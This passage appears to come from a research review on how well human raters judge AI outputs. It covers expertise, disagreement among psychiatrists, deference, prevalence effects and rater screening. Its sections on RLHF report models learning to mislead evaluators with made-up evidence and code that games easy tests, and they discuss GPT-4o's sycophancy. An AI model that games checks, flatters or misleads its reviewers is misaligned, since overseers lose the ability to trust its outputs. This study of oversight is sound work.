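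A correlation of 0.19 is easy to miss. A study needs about 29 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but about 220 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.19. With 136 people, the number of radiologists whose backgrounds Yu and colleagues knew, a study would have about a 60% chance of detecting it. If half of the variance in the test scores came from luck, the correlation would fall again, to 0.13, and the study would need about 440 people for an 80% chance.

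Restriction of range could therefore partly explain why Yu and colleagues found no predictor, since all of their participants were radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues, whose readers ranged from beginners to veterans, did find that experience helped against a misleading AI. But a narrow range can't explain the results on lie detection, where researchers compared professionals with students who had no relevant experience. The Greek teachers' years of experience also varied, with a standard deviation of about 11, but they all had the little knowledge that the task required.

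### Novices, experts and seniority

Seniority can be a poor predictor of skill among experts even when experts are much better than novices. For example, d′ on some task might rise from 0 for a novice to 1.8 after five years of practice and 2.0 after fifteen. Replacing the experts with novices would then lower d′ by at least 1.8, while the extra ten years of practice would raise it by only 0.2.

Results on mammograms are consistent with this. The pilot study *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* tested how well readers found tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of breast cancer. Radiologists with up to ten years in their post had a hit rate of 72%, compared with 53% for trainees, who had been reading mammograms for seven months on average. This was the only significant difference between the seniority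 groups. It may partly reflect a greater readiness to flag mammograms as suspicious, because the groups' ROC results, which don't depend on the threshold for flagging, weren't significantly different. Radiologists with heavier workloads didn't read better either. Those who read 101 to 200 cases a week correctly cleared 59% of the normal mammograms, while those who read 20 or fewer cleared 75%. The sample was small and the study made many comparisons, so either difference could be due to chance.

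Sorting the other results by the comparison they make shows how little some of them say about novices:

| | Experts compared with novices | More experienced experts compared with less experienced ones |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Not tested | No clear difference in gains from AI |
| Goulas and colleagues | Not tested | No clear difference in the effect of the AI label |
| Meissner and Kassin | Similar sensitivity, but experts readier to see deceit | – |
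| Kassin and colleagues, first experiment | Experts less accurate | More years, lower sensitivity |

Only the research on detecting lies supports the claim that experts are no better than novices, and the cues in that task are weak. The studies of radiologists and teachers give a developer no reason to replace qualified people with unqualified ones. It would be a mistake to take any of these studies as grounds for hiring students instead of pharmacists to check a chatbot's answers about drug doses. It would be more reasonable to ask whether a pharmacist with 25 years of experience is worth twice the fee of one with eight.

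## What can be measured when experts disagree about what counts as good?

When a chatbot recommends a drug dose, a rater can check the dose against a reference book. But two qualified people can read the same reply to someone who feels hopeless, notice the same things in it, and still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

Suppose a rater reviews 100 chatbot replies to distressed users. Half don't remind the user that they're talking to an AI, and half don't suggest professional help. The two omissions are unrelated, so 25 replies have both. The rater cares only about the reminder, and flags 90% of the replies that lack it and 10% of those that include it. If the standard requires the reminder, the rater's sensitivity (d′) is 2.56. If it instead requires a suggestion of professional help, the rater has flagged half of the flawed replies and half of the sound ones, so d′ is zero. The verdicts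 are the same in both cases, so the rater's sensitivity is undefined until someone chooses a standard.

Researchers can set the standard for what counts as good by teaching it to participants. *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, by Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, reports experiments on gender discrimination in which participants first learned a rule for deciding from three performance scores whether an employee deserved a raise. They then reviewed a company's decisions and flagged any that might be biased. The researchers counted decisions that broke the rule as the signal, so they could measure participants' sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c). Thresholds differed a lot between decisions that denied a raise and decisions that granted one, while sensitivity differed only slightly. Jakob and colleagues traced the difference in threshold to what people considered a fair standard. So when two raters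 differ in c, they may hold different standards rather than need different amounts of evidence.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts would agree when the stakes were high. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD, and collected 90 replies from each of four language models. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practicing on examples. Each then scored all 360 replies alone on eight qualities, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

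The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance between raters' averages + remaining variance)

An ICC of 1 means that the raters give identical scores, and 0 means that you can't tell from a score how the output differs from others. An ICC below 0.40 is poor by a common guideline.

| Quality | ICC | Average score, A | Average score, B | Average score, C |
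|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

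Some of these figures may be low because the replies were so similar in quality. Psychiatrist C's average of 4.78 for likelihood of harm means at least 78% of the replies got a perfect 5. When quality hardly varies, even small disagreements make up most of the variance in ratings, another case of restriction of range.

Disagreement also depended on the subject. Scores for replies about suicidal thoughts were on average 0.60 points from the three psychiatrists' mean, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Scores for replies about hallucinations were as far from the mean as those for suicidal thoughts. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is probably real but small, at about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

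### Frameworks or carelessness?

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterward and concluded that each had applied a coherent clinical framework. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, B asked whether it would lead the person to seek help, and C looked for attention to cultural context and openness about what an AI can't do.

The scores for boundaries support this conclusion best. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and told the interviewer that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The other 28 replies averaged about 3.6, so C was evidently applying a strict rule rather than clicking without reading. A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

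The rubric made this conflict worse. A score of 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 meant a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A reply that recommends a doctor but has no disclaimer fits half of each description. C's rule leads to a 2 and A's to a 4. The average is 3, which describes a different reply, one with a partial disclaimer and somewhat bossy advice. Jafari and colleagues see the disagreement as an irreducible conflict of values. The psychiatrists may never agree on how much a disclaimer matters, but separate scores for the disclaimer and the referral would have shown whether they agreed about what was in the reply.

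Two other statistics are weaker evidence than they look. C gave 92% of all replies a 2 for boundaries, so the 96% rate among replies that A scored 4 is only slightly higher. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was also negative (−0.20), which Jafari and colleagues interpret as one psychiatrist scoring high where the others scored low. But a large gap in strictness can produce a negative alpha by itself. Alpha compares the disagreement on each reply with the disagreement that would remain if someone shuffled all the scores. If A gave every reply a 4 and C gave every reply a 2, they would always be two points apart, whereas about half of the shuffled pairs would match. Alpha would be about −1, even though neither rater's scores depended on the replies.

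The paper also interprets its harm scores backwards. It takes C's high scores to mean that C saw the most danger, but a 5 in the rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least. C was therefore the strictest of the three on boundaries and empathy but the most lenient on harm. A statistical model that adjusts for each rater's overall severity would not capture this difference. The frameworks don't predict the harm scores very well either, since B found more harm in the replies than A did, even though A put safety first.

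Differences in values also don't seem to fully explain why the psychiatrists agreed so little on correctness, the quality closest to a matter of fact. Each psychiatrist scored each reply once, so nobody knows how often they would have scored the same reply differently a second time. They explained their approaches after scoring, and people can usually find reasons for what they have already done.

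The three psychiatrists may disagree partly because they all lack the same knowledge. B argued that a safe but cold reply can make someone close the chat and never try again. A study that followed users could test this prediction. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgments of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance. If nobody knows which replies keep people alive, psychiatrists with identical values could still disagree about which replies are good.

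### Agreement below zero

Experts can disagree just as much about technical work. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had AI systems plan and carry out an analysis of public genetic data to find a set of genes that predicts which lung cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. Two experts rated the overall quality of 21 outputs on a seven-point scale without knowing which system had produced them. The ICC for a single expert's rating was −0.15.

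The true ICC in this setting is a share of variance, so it can't be negative, but an estimate of it can. Researchers estimate the variance between outputs by taking the spread of their average scores and subtracting the spread expected from the raters' disagreement alone. The result is negative if the averages are closer together than that disagreement would predict. For instance, if one expert gives three outputs 5, 6 and 5, and the other gives them 6, 5 and 6, the experts disagree on every output, but every output averages 5.5, so the estimate is negative.

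Two experts can have a negative ICC without holding opposite views. These experts' scores differed by only 0.67 points on average. Two people who tossed coins to choose between 5 and 6 would differ by half a point on average, and their true ICC would be zero. With 21 outputs, the estimate could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction, so −0.15 is compatible with no agreement or slight agreement. The experts placed most outputs in the same part of the scale but gave no reliable indication of which were better.

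As a result, the study could not show whether a package of research instructions and tools improved the outputs, which was its main question. (Yao and colleagues work for the company behind the package.) Average quality was 0.39 points higher with the package, but this difference was too small to rule out chance. The four less specialized reviewers, two for each output, agreed more about how risky the outputs were (ICC = 0.45), but they may have shared a mistaken impression.

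Unlike the dispute over disclaimers, much of this one is about facts, such as whether a set of genes predicts how new patients respond. Yao and colleagues didn't check whether the proposed genes were biologically valid, but someone could, and could then test the experts' ratings against the results.

### More than one reasonable verdict

Sometimes a single rater can see reasons for two different verdicts. "I'm going to kill you" may be a threat or a joke between friends, and a rater who sees only that sentence can't tell which. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when context is missing or when the instructions define a word such as "toxic" too vaguely. Most rating tasks use forced choice, in which the rater must pick one answer anyway.

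Suppose 60% of raters call a comment toxic and the rest call it not toxic. Perhaps each rater was sure of their answer, or perhaps they all thought both answers were reasonable and 60% happened to pick "toxic". The share who would accept the label "toxic" is 60% in the first case and 100% in the second, which matters to moderators who want to block anything people could reasonably consider toxic. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish these cases unless raters have instructions for what to do when several answers seem right. Hiring more raters doesn't help, since infinitely many patterns of opinion fit the same result.

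Indeterminate items can also make equally perceptive raters look different. A test might have 100 outputs, 80 with a clear verdict and 20 that could reasonably go either way. The answer key lists half of each group as flawed. Two raters get every clear case right. One flags all the doubtful outputs, for a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The other accepts them all, for rates of 80% and 0%. The first rater looks much stricter, even though the two disagree only on outputs where either verdict is defensible.

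Guerdan and colleagues studied this problem in AI judges, models that rate other models' outputs in place of people. Developers usually choose the judge that best matches the ratings people give when they must pick a single answer. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In it, the usual method picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by a method that allows for several reasonable answers. The 31% figure is a worst case. The existing data sets didn't record which answers people had found reasonable, so the team tried a range of assumptions based on how AI models behaved.

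The framework leads to four recommendations:

- Tell raters how to handle doubtful cases, for example with a "maybe" option and a definition of when to use it.
- Where that isn't possible, let raters select every answer they consider reasonable, and compare judges on those sets of answers.
- If forced-choice ratings already exist, collect both kinds of answer for a small sample, and use it to estimate how people choose when they are torn. In the experiments, 100 items worked almost as well as full data.
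- If forced choices are all there is, compare the full split of human answers with the judge's, instead of only the majority verdict.

Letting raters select several answers takes more effort and may cost more. Whoever uses the ratings must also decide how to treat items with more than one answer. A moderator might block every comment that could reasonably be read as toxic, while a researcher studying online arguments might keep them.

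### What are raters supplying?

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about something, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. In the last role their verdict counts because of who they are, much as a legislature's vote does, and not because it is likely to be correct. "Better rater" means something different in each role:

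| Raters supply | A better rater is one who | Verdicts to score them against |
|---|---|---|
| An extension of the designers' judgment | Predicts more accurately what the designers would decide | The designers' own |
| Evidence about facts | Is right more often | Established facts |
| Evidence about a community's views | Predicts those views better, unless raters serve only as a sample | The community's, from a survey |
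| Authority as a population | Doesn't exist, though one panel can be more representative than another | None |

OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences. They tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, which makes sense if raters are there to extend the designers' judgment. Choosing raters because they agree with the designers, or with each other, would make no sense for a panel meant to represent the public. Such a panel can still exclude people who don't read the outputs, because random clicks don't reflect their opinions.

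Raters often can't tell which role they have. OpenAI's instructions asked them to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying by whose standard. Coyne suspects such instructions partly explain why raters often disagree, since some may be guessing at company policy while others give their own opinion. More exact questions could help. For example, "Which best fits company policy?" asks raters to extend the designers' judgment, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks them for evidence about a community.

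The psychiatrists had a rubric but no such guidance about their role. They are well placed to judge whether a reply matches clinical knowledge. But recruiting more skilled psychiatrists wouldn't settle how insistently a chatbot should say that it is an AI, because that is partly a policy question, and three psychiatrists don't represent the public or the patients who will read the replies.

### Error to reduce, or information to keep?

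The usual response to disagreement is to treat it as error and average the ratings. This works well when raters make independent mistakes about facts. In the psychiatrists' study, averaging all three scores would raise the overall ICC from 0.27 to 0.53. Removing careless ratings is also worthwhile. Jafari and colleagues cite simulations in which even a little random noise badly damaged reward models.

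Other researchers regard disagreement as information about the item or about people's values. Jafari and colleagues point to DICES, a collection of safety ratings in which raters' demographics predicted their disagreements. Random carelessness wouldn't produce this pattern, although differences in care between groups might. On this view, averaging the ratings is an unacknowledged policy decision, because it produces a compromise that nobody chose or would defend. Jafari and colleagues also doubt that longer discussion would help, since raters might agree merely to conform.

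The second view is right about disclaimers, but applying it to every disagreement would excuse mistakes. A psychiatrist who overlooked a dangerous sentence could always claim to hold a different framework. Having raters judge some replies again a few weeks later, without their earlier scores, would help distinguish mistakes from differences in framework. A rater who reverses many verdicts isn't applying a stable standard, but consistent verdicts may reflect either a stable standard or a repeated mistake. For questions of fact, developers should treat disagreement as a sign that somebody is wrong, and find out who. If raters consistently disagree about a question of value, developers who collect more data will only measure the split more precisely.

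### Partial remedies

Developers can still test raters on a mix of outputs that are unacceptable under every defensible standard and outputs that are acceptable under all of them. A reply that tells a suicidal user a lethal dose is unacceptable under all three psychiatrists' stated approaches, so a rater who misses it has made an error. But such violations tend to be obvious, so good raters will all score close to 100%, and the test won't show who would notice subtler harm.

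Researchers can also score raters against each stated standard separately. In the example of the 100 replies, this would reveal a rater who is excellent at finding missing reminders but ignores missing referrals. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their framework before they start rating. A rater who can pick a standard afterward will often find one that makes their ratings look accurate. Someone who guesses on 20 replies, half of them flawed, has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right by any particular standard, but about a 10% chance of doing so by at least one of five unrelated standards.

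Developers can often replace a disputed question with several factual ones, such as whether the reply states that it comes from an AI, recommends professional help, or offers a diagnosis. Raters' answers to these can be right or wrong, so each question has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and A and C could probably agree on nearly all of the answers. Someone must then decide how much each feature matters. Coyne would choose who decides based on the question, and Jafari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts whose approach suits the setting. A crisis line could do this because its staff know roughly who is calling. Developers of a general-purpose chatbot can't tell in advance whether the next user will be curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger, and those users may need different replies.

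## What leads raters to accept bad outputs?

Even when everyone agrees on the standard, raters accept outputs that violate it. Some can't tell flawed outputs from sound ones, so their sensitivity (d′) is low. Others suspect a flaw but won't flag it unless they are more certain, so their threshold (c) is lenient. A rater can also recognize a flaw and choose not to flag it. Studies are rarely designed to separate these causes, but the figures they report often allow it.

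### Deferring to an AI that is usually right

A rater who can't judge an answer can still go by the AI's track record. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether having time to check the answer changes that. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK and gave each one 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban.

Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read an answer from an early version of GPT-4 and gave a new estimate. They knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% were correct. Next they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without chatbots, and gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

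Participants' final answers were right 74% of the time, or 73% with the research questions. Accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have been right 75% of the time, without 16 hours of research.

After the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they could partly tell the difference. Many said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and had taken this as support. That is reasonable if a search would probably have exposed a wrong answer. But someone who weighed the evidence correctly would on average lose confidence in wrong answers, however much they trusted the AI at first. These participants gained confidence instead, so they overestimated how strongly their searches supported the AI.

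Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the habit of favoring information that fits what we already believe. This is plausible, but every participant saw GPT-4's answer before searching. People who searched without seeing it might have settled on the same wrong answers, since GPT-4 had already answered these questions incorrectly. There were also only 12 questions, so a few misleading search results could have a large effect on the findings.

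Raters became more confident in both right and wrong answers, which is a shift toward acceptance. Their confidence rose more for right answers, which shows some sensitivity to the difference, but we can't tell how much from the accuracy figure. Raters would score 74% if they almost never rejected an answer, but also if they rejected 26% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of 0.64.

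The research questions seem to have lowered sensitivity slightly. People who had them gained less confidence in GPT-4's right answers than people without them, and just as much in its wrong ones. Experts who looked at the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% of the research questions would probably have steered a layperson toward the truth. People may have worked through the list instead of looking for the mistake. But the harm appeared only in the first of two groups of recruits, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly.

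Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may not carry over to settings where checking is easier, for example because the judges are experts. A surgeon can recognize a bad answer about surgery without looking it up. The advanced radiology residents who resisted misleading cancer estimates are one example of such experts. In the freelancers' study, people who reported medical, legal or invented-language experience did no better, but the study asked about experience with a yes-or-no question, which is a poor test of expertise.

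### When deference looks like oversight

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the model or people did alone. They suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

Recchia and colleagues reviewed the transcripts and found that on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Participants who sent none did best. The researchers suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and let the model answer the rest.

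That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without any skill at finding the model's errors. If a person knows 40% of the answers, and the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows them, together they score 40% + 60% × 70%, or 82%. If the questions are harder and the model is better, so that the person knows 5% and the model gets 90% right, they score 90.5%, but the person corrects only one in 20 of the model's errors. The person's sensitivity is perfect on the questions they know and zero on the others, where they accept every answer.

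The transcripts don't prove that people did this. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern even if everyone questioned the model diligently. The pattern also didn't appear in a second test, with questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed. Recchia and colleagues reply that nobody could have known those answers in advance, so nobody could have used the strategy. Their reanalysis is best read as offering a rival explanation that the original experiment can't rule out.

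Talking with a model doesn't always help either. In a smaller experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5 and got 69% right. The model alone got 75%, so they would have done better by simply accepting its answers. Participants who also saw arguments for both answers got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

### Confident writing

Tone is another cue for raters who can't easily check the facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then had crowdworkers mark errors in the outputs. The researchers also checked a sample themselves and found that the crowdworkers had reported too few factual errors. The shortfall was larger for assertive text than for cautious text.

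People's first suspicion about chatbots is often that their assertive writing leads raters to accept bad outputs, and the experiment supports this. But it compares only how many outputs raters flagged in total, so it doesn't show whether assertive writing makes raters worse at telling bad outputs from sound ones or just less willing to flag any output. If 20 of 100 outputs contain an error and raters flag 12, all 12 flags may be correct, or raters may have caught four errors and wrongly flagged eight sound outputs.

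Another part of the study suggests that raters' overall impression of an output affects how they rate its individual qualities. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some outputs next to the wrong request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, although the request doesn't change whether a statement is true. The same habit could lead raters to overrate the accuracy of a well-written answer.

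Raters who spot a factual error may still not lower their overall score much. A separate group of raters scored the same kind of outputs for overall quality, and their scores fell far less for factual errors than for refusals to answer. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, so a developer who trains a model on overall scores may make its writing more confident without intending to.

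### Training that rewards convincing answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this danger. The researchers trained two small open models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training. Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers; they had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs; they had ten minutes for each and could run the code.

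Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the verdicts a lot:

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted | All verdicts that were mistaken | Rise in outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
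| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Wen and colleagues call the first of these figures the false positive rate. With a flaw as the signal, it is the miss rate.

The other two columns show whether evaluators merely became more lenient. If the models are right as often as before, each extra miss adds one approval and one mistake, while each extra false alarm adds a mistake but removes an approval. So, per 100 outputs,

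extra misses = (rise in mistakes + rise in approvals) / 2

extra false alarms = (rise in mistakes − rise in approvals) / 2

For the programs, this gives about 14 more misses and no change in false alarms. Leniency alone would have reduced false alarms. In the first row of the table, evaluators made about 11 more misses and five more false alarms. In the second, they made eight more misses and only one fewer false alarm. They lost sensitivity in all three cases and, on the whole, also became more lenient.

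Training made the models' outputs harder to judge. The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. Lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' mistakes, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

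It is now in doubt whether ordinary training produces such outputs. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found that the reward models for the questions never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The code also cut the passages so short for the model in training that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer. On those questions, neither the model nor the reward model could find the answer, so the model could learn little except persuasion.

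Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They say they don't dispute the general risk. According to them, Wen's team meant for the reward model not to see the whole text, because human judges in an earlier experiment hadn't seen it either.

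Evaluators did find these particular outputs harder to judge, and the criticism doesn't change that. It does weaken the claim that standard RLHF would have produced them. Still, a reward model without the passage is much like a rater who lacks the knowledge to check an answer, so the flawed setup may fairly represent training on questions that are beyond the raters. Wen and colleagues' follow-up is consistent with this, since evaluators' misses rose much less when the models were rewarded for being correct.

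Later experiments have shown more about the outputs than about the raters. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. It also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured on a test set about marketplace products. On political questions, vague "weasel words" rose by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%, with smaller rises in unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with selective truths). Satisfied evaluators may have missed the misleading language (a problem of sensitivity) or noticed it and not minded (a problem of threshold), and we can't tell which from satisfaction ratings.

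### Rare flaws

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in an X-rayed bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

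*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Searchers needed much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. Their threshold shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity didn't change reliably. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

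Professional training doesn't seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners showed the effect.

Becoming more lenient as flaws become rarer can be reasonable, because the best threshold for accepting an output also becomes more lenient. It is a mistake when the remaining flaws are the most serious ones, as when an AI agent behaves well 999 times and deletes a database on the thousandth.

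Raters' tendency to miss rare flaws matters more as models improve. At the miss rates from the early experiment, raters checking 1,000 outputs would miss 35 of 500 flaws when half the outputs are flawed, and 3 of 10 when 1% are. Each flaw is then about four times as likely to get through. Developers could also overestimate their progress. Suppose raters catch 80% of flaws when 10% of outputs are flawed, but only 60% when 1% are. The number of flaws they catch would fall about thirteenfold, while the actual number would fall tenfold.

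The prevalence effect seems to depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when searchers were told after every item whether they had been right, since nearly every message confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Without feedback, some experiments show no shift, and in certain sorting tasks people even start to count borderline cases as targets when clear ones become rare. Many AI raters are never told whether they were right, so we might expect them not to show the prevalence effect.

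Raters probably accept more bad outputs when they expect flaws to be rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells in each batch but got no feedback after the practice rounds. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. People who use a good chatbot every day also come to expect few flaws, without being told how rare they are.

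A second experiment by Epping and colleagues changed how common participants expected cancerous cells to be, but not the cells they had to label. On DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images, 290 participants sorted cells, 20% of which were cancerous. The researchers mixed in seeded items, on which participants learned whether they had been right. When 20% of the seeded items were also cancerous, participants missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the healthy ones. When half of the seeded items were cancerous, participants missed fewer cancerous cells and wrongly flagged more healthy ones.

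Image classifiers trained on the raters' labels reproduced most of this leniency. Labels that combined nine people's yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells in the first condition, and classifiers trained on those labels missed 24% of the cancerous cells in new images.

Cells and X-rayed bags take seconds to inspect, but a long report or the log of an agent's actions takes longer, and a reviewer who expects nothing wrong may also stop reading early. That would lower sensitivity as well, because the reviewer would have no evidence about errors in the unread part. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested something similar on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts against companies' financial statements by looking up one line at a time. It looked up more lines when the researchers told it that errors were more common. It caught 32% of seeded errors when allowed one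 lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may not behave like Claude.

### Noticing a flaw and leaving it

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) recorded raters' suspicions separately from their final ratings. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. Participants knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

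If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the AI's correct scores. They had some skill at telling the two apart (d′ = 1.13) and leaned toward accepting scores (c = +0.72). About a quarter of the scores in this comparison were planted errors, so if missing an error and flagging a correct score were equally bad, the best c would have been about +1.0, which is more lenient than the experts were. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

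The experts seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad output without changing their ratings, but the low revision rate is weak evidence for this. The planted errors were in the AI's scores, and the experts had chosen their own scores before seeing them, so an expert who thought the AI was wrong had good reason not to revise. The result does show that a developer who keeps only the final scores will lose most of the experts' objections.

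In the same study, the narrator of a video on meiosis, the way cells divide to make eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. The AI judge caught the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation in the first round without noticing it. One of them remarked that they didn't know enough to judge.

Other experiments give better evidence that people hold back from acting. Beck and colleagues' raters were more lenient when they had to type in the correct figure for each one they flagged, and the Greek teachers adjusted wrong grades only partway toward the fair score.

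The people who notice a problem can also be different from those who decide what to do about it. OpenAI launched the sycophantic update to GPT-4o because trial users liked it, even though some expert testers were uneasy. OpenAI said that the automated test results had also looked good, and that the testers were mainly concerned with the model's tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block one mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause.

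OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

We can't calculate d′ or c for anyone in this episode, since nobody had a set of replies with known verdicts, but the users and the testers seem to have failed to stop the update for different reasons. Users were asked, in effect, whether they liked a reply, and people like flattery, so the flaw itself could raise their approval. No change of threshold would fix that. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), likewise blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The testers had picked up a real signal, but the company, not the testers, set a lenient threshold by requiring more than an uneasy feeling before it would stop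 a launch.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behavior, including when the metrics look good but testers' impressions are bad. This should catch more bad updates, but it will also delay some good ones. How many depends on how often testers suspect a problem with an update that turns out to be fine, and OpenAI's account doesn't include that figure.

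## How are raters selected, and what test would find the good ones?

To find out how often raters raise false alarms, a developer has to show them outputs already confirmed to be fine. When developers describe how they choose raters, they more often mention checking credentials, comparing applicants' verdicts with researchers', screening out people who aren't paying attention, and reading writing samples.

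### Two early screens

OpenAI found the raters for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data supplier. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how it screened them. Applicants flagged sensitive content, such as toxic or sexual text, and ranked several outputs for the same request. The researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Applicants also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, and wrote replies to sensitive requests, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. OpenAI used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and a writing grade of 6, and made the final choice subjectively.

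Flagging and ranking are good tests for choosing raters because they are samples of the work. But percent agreement, like percent correct, can be high even for an applicant who can't tell the items apart. If only a quarter of the items had been sensitive, an applicant who flagged nothing would have reached 75% agreement.

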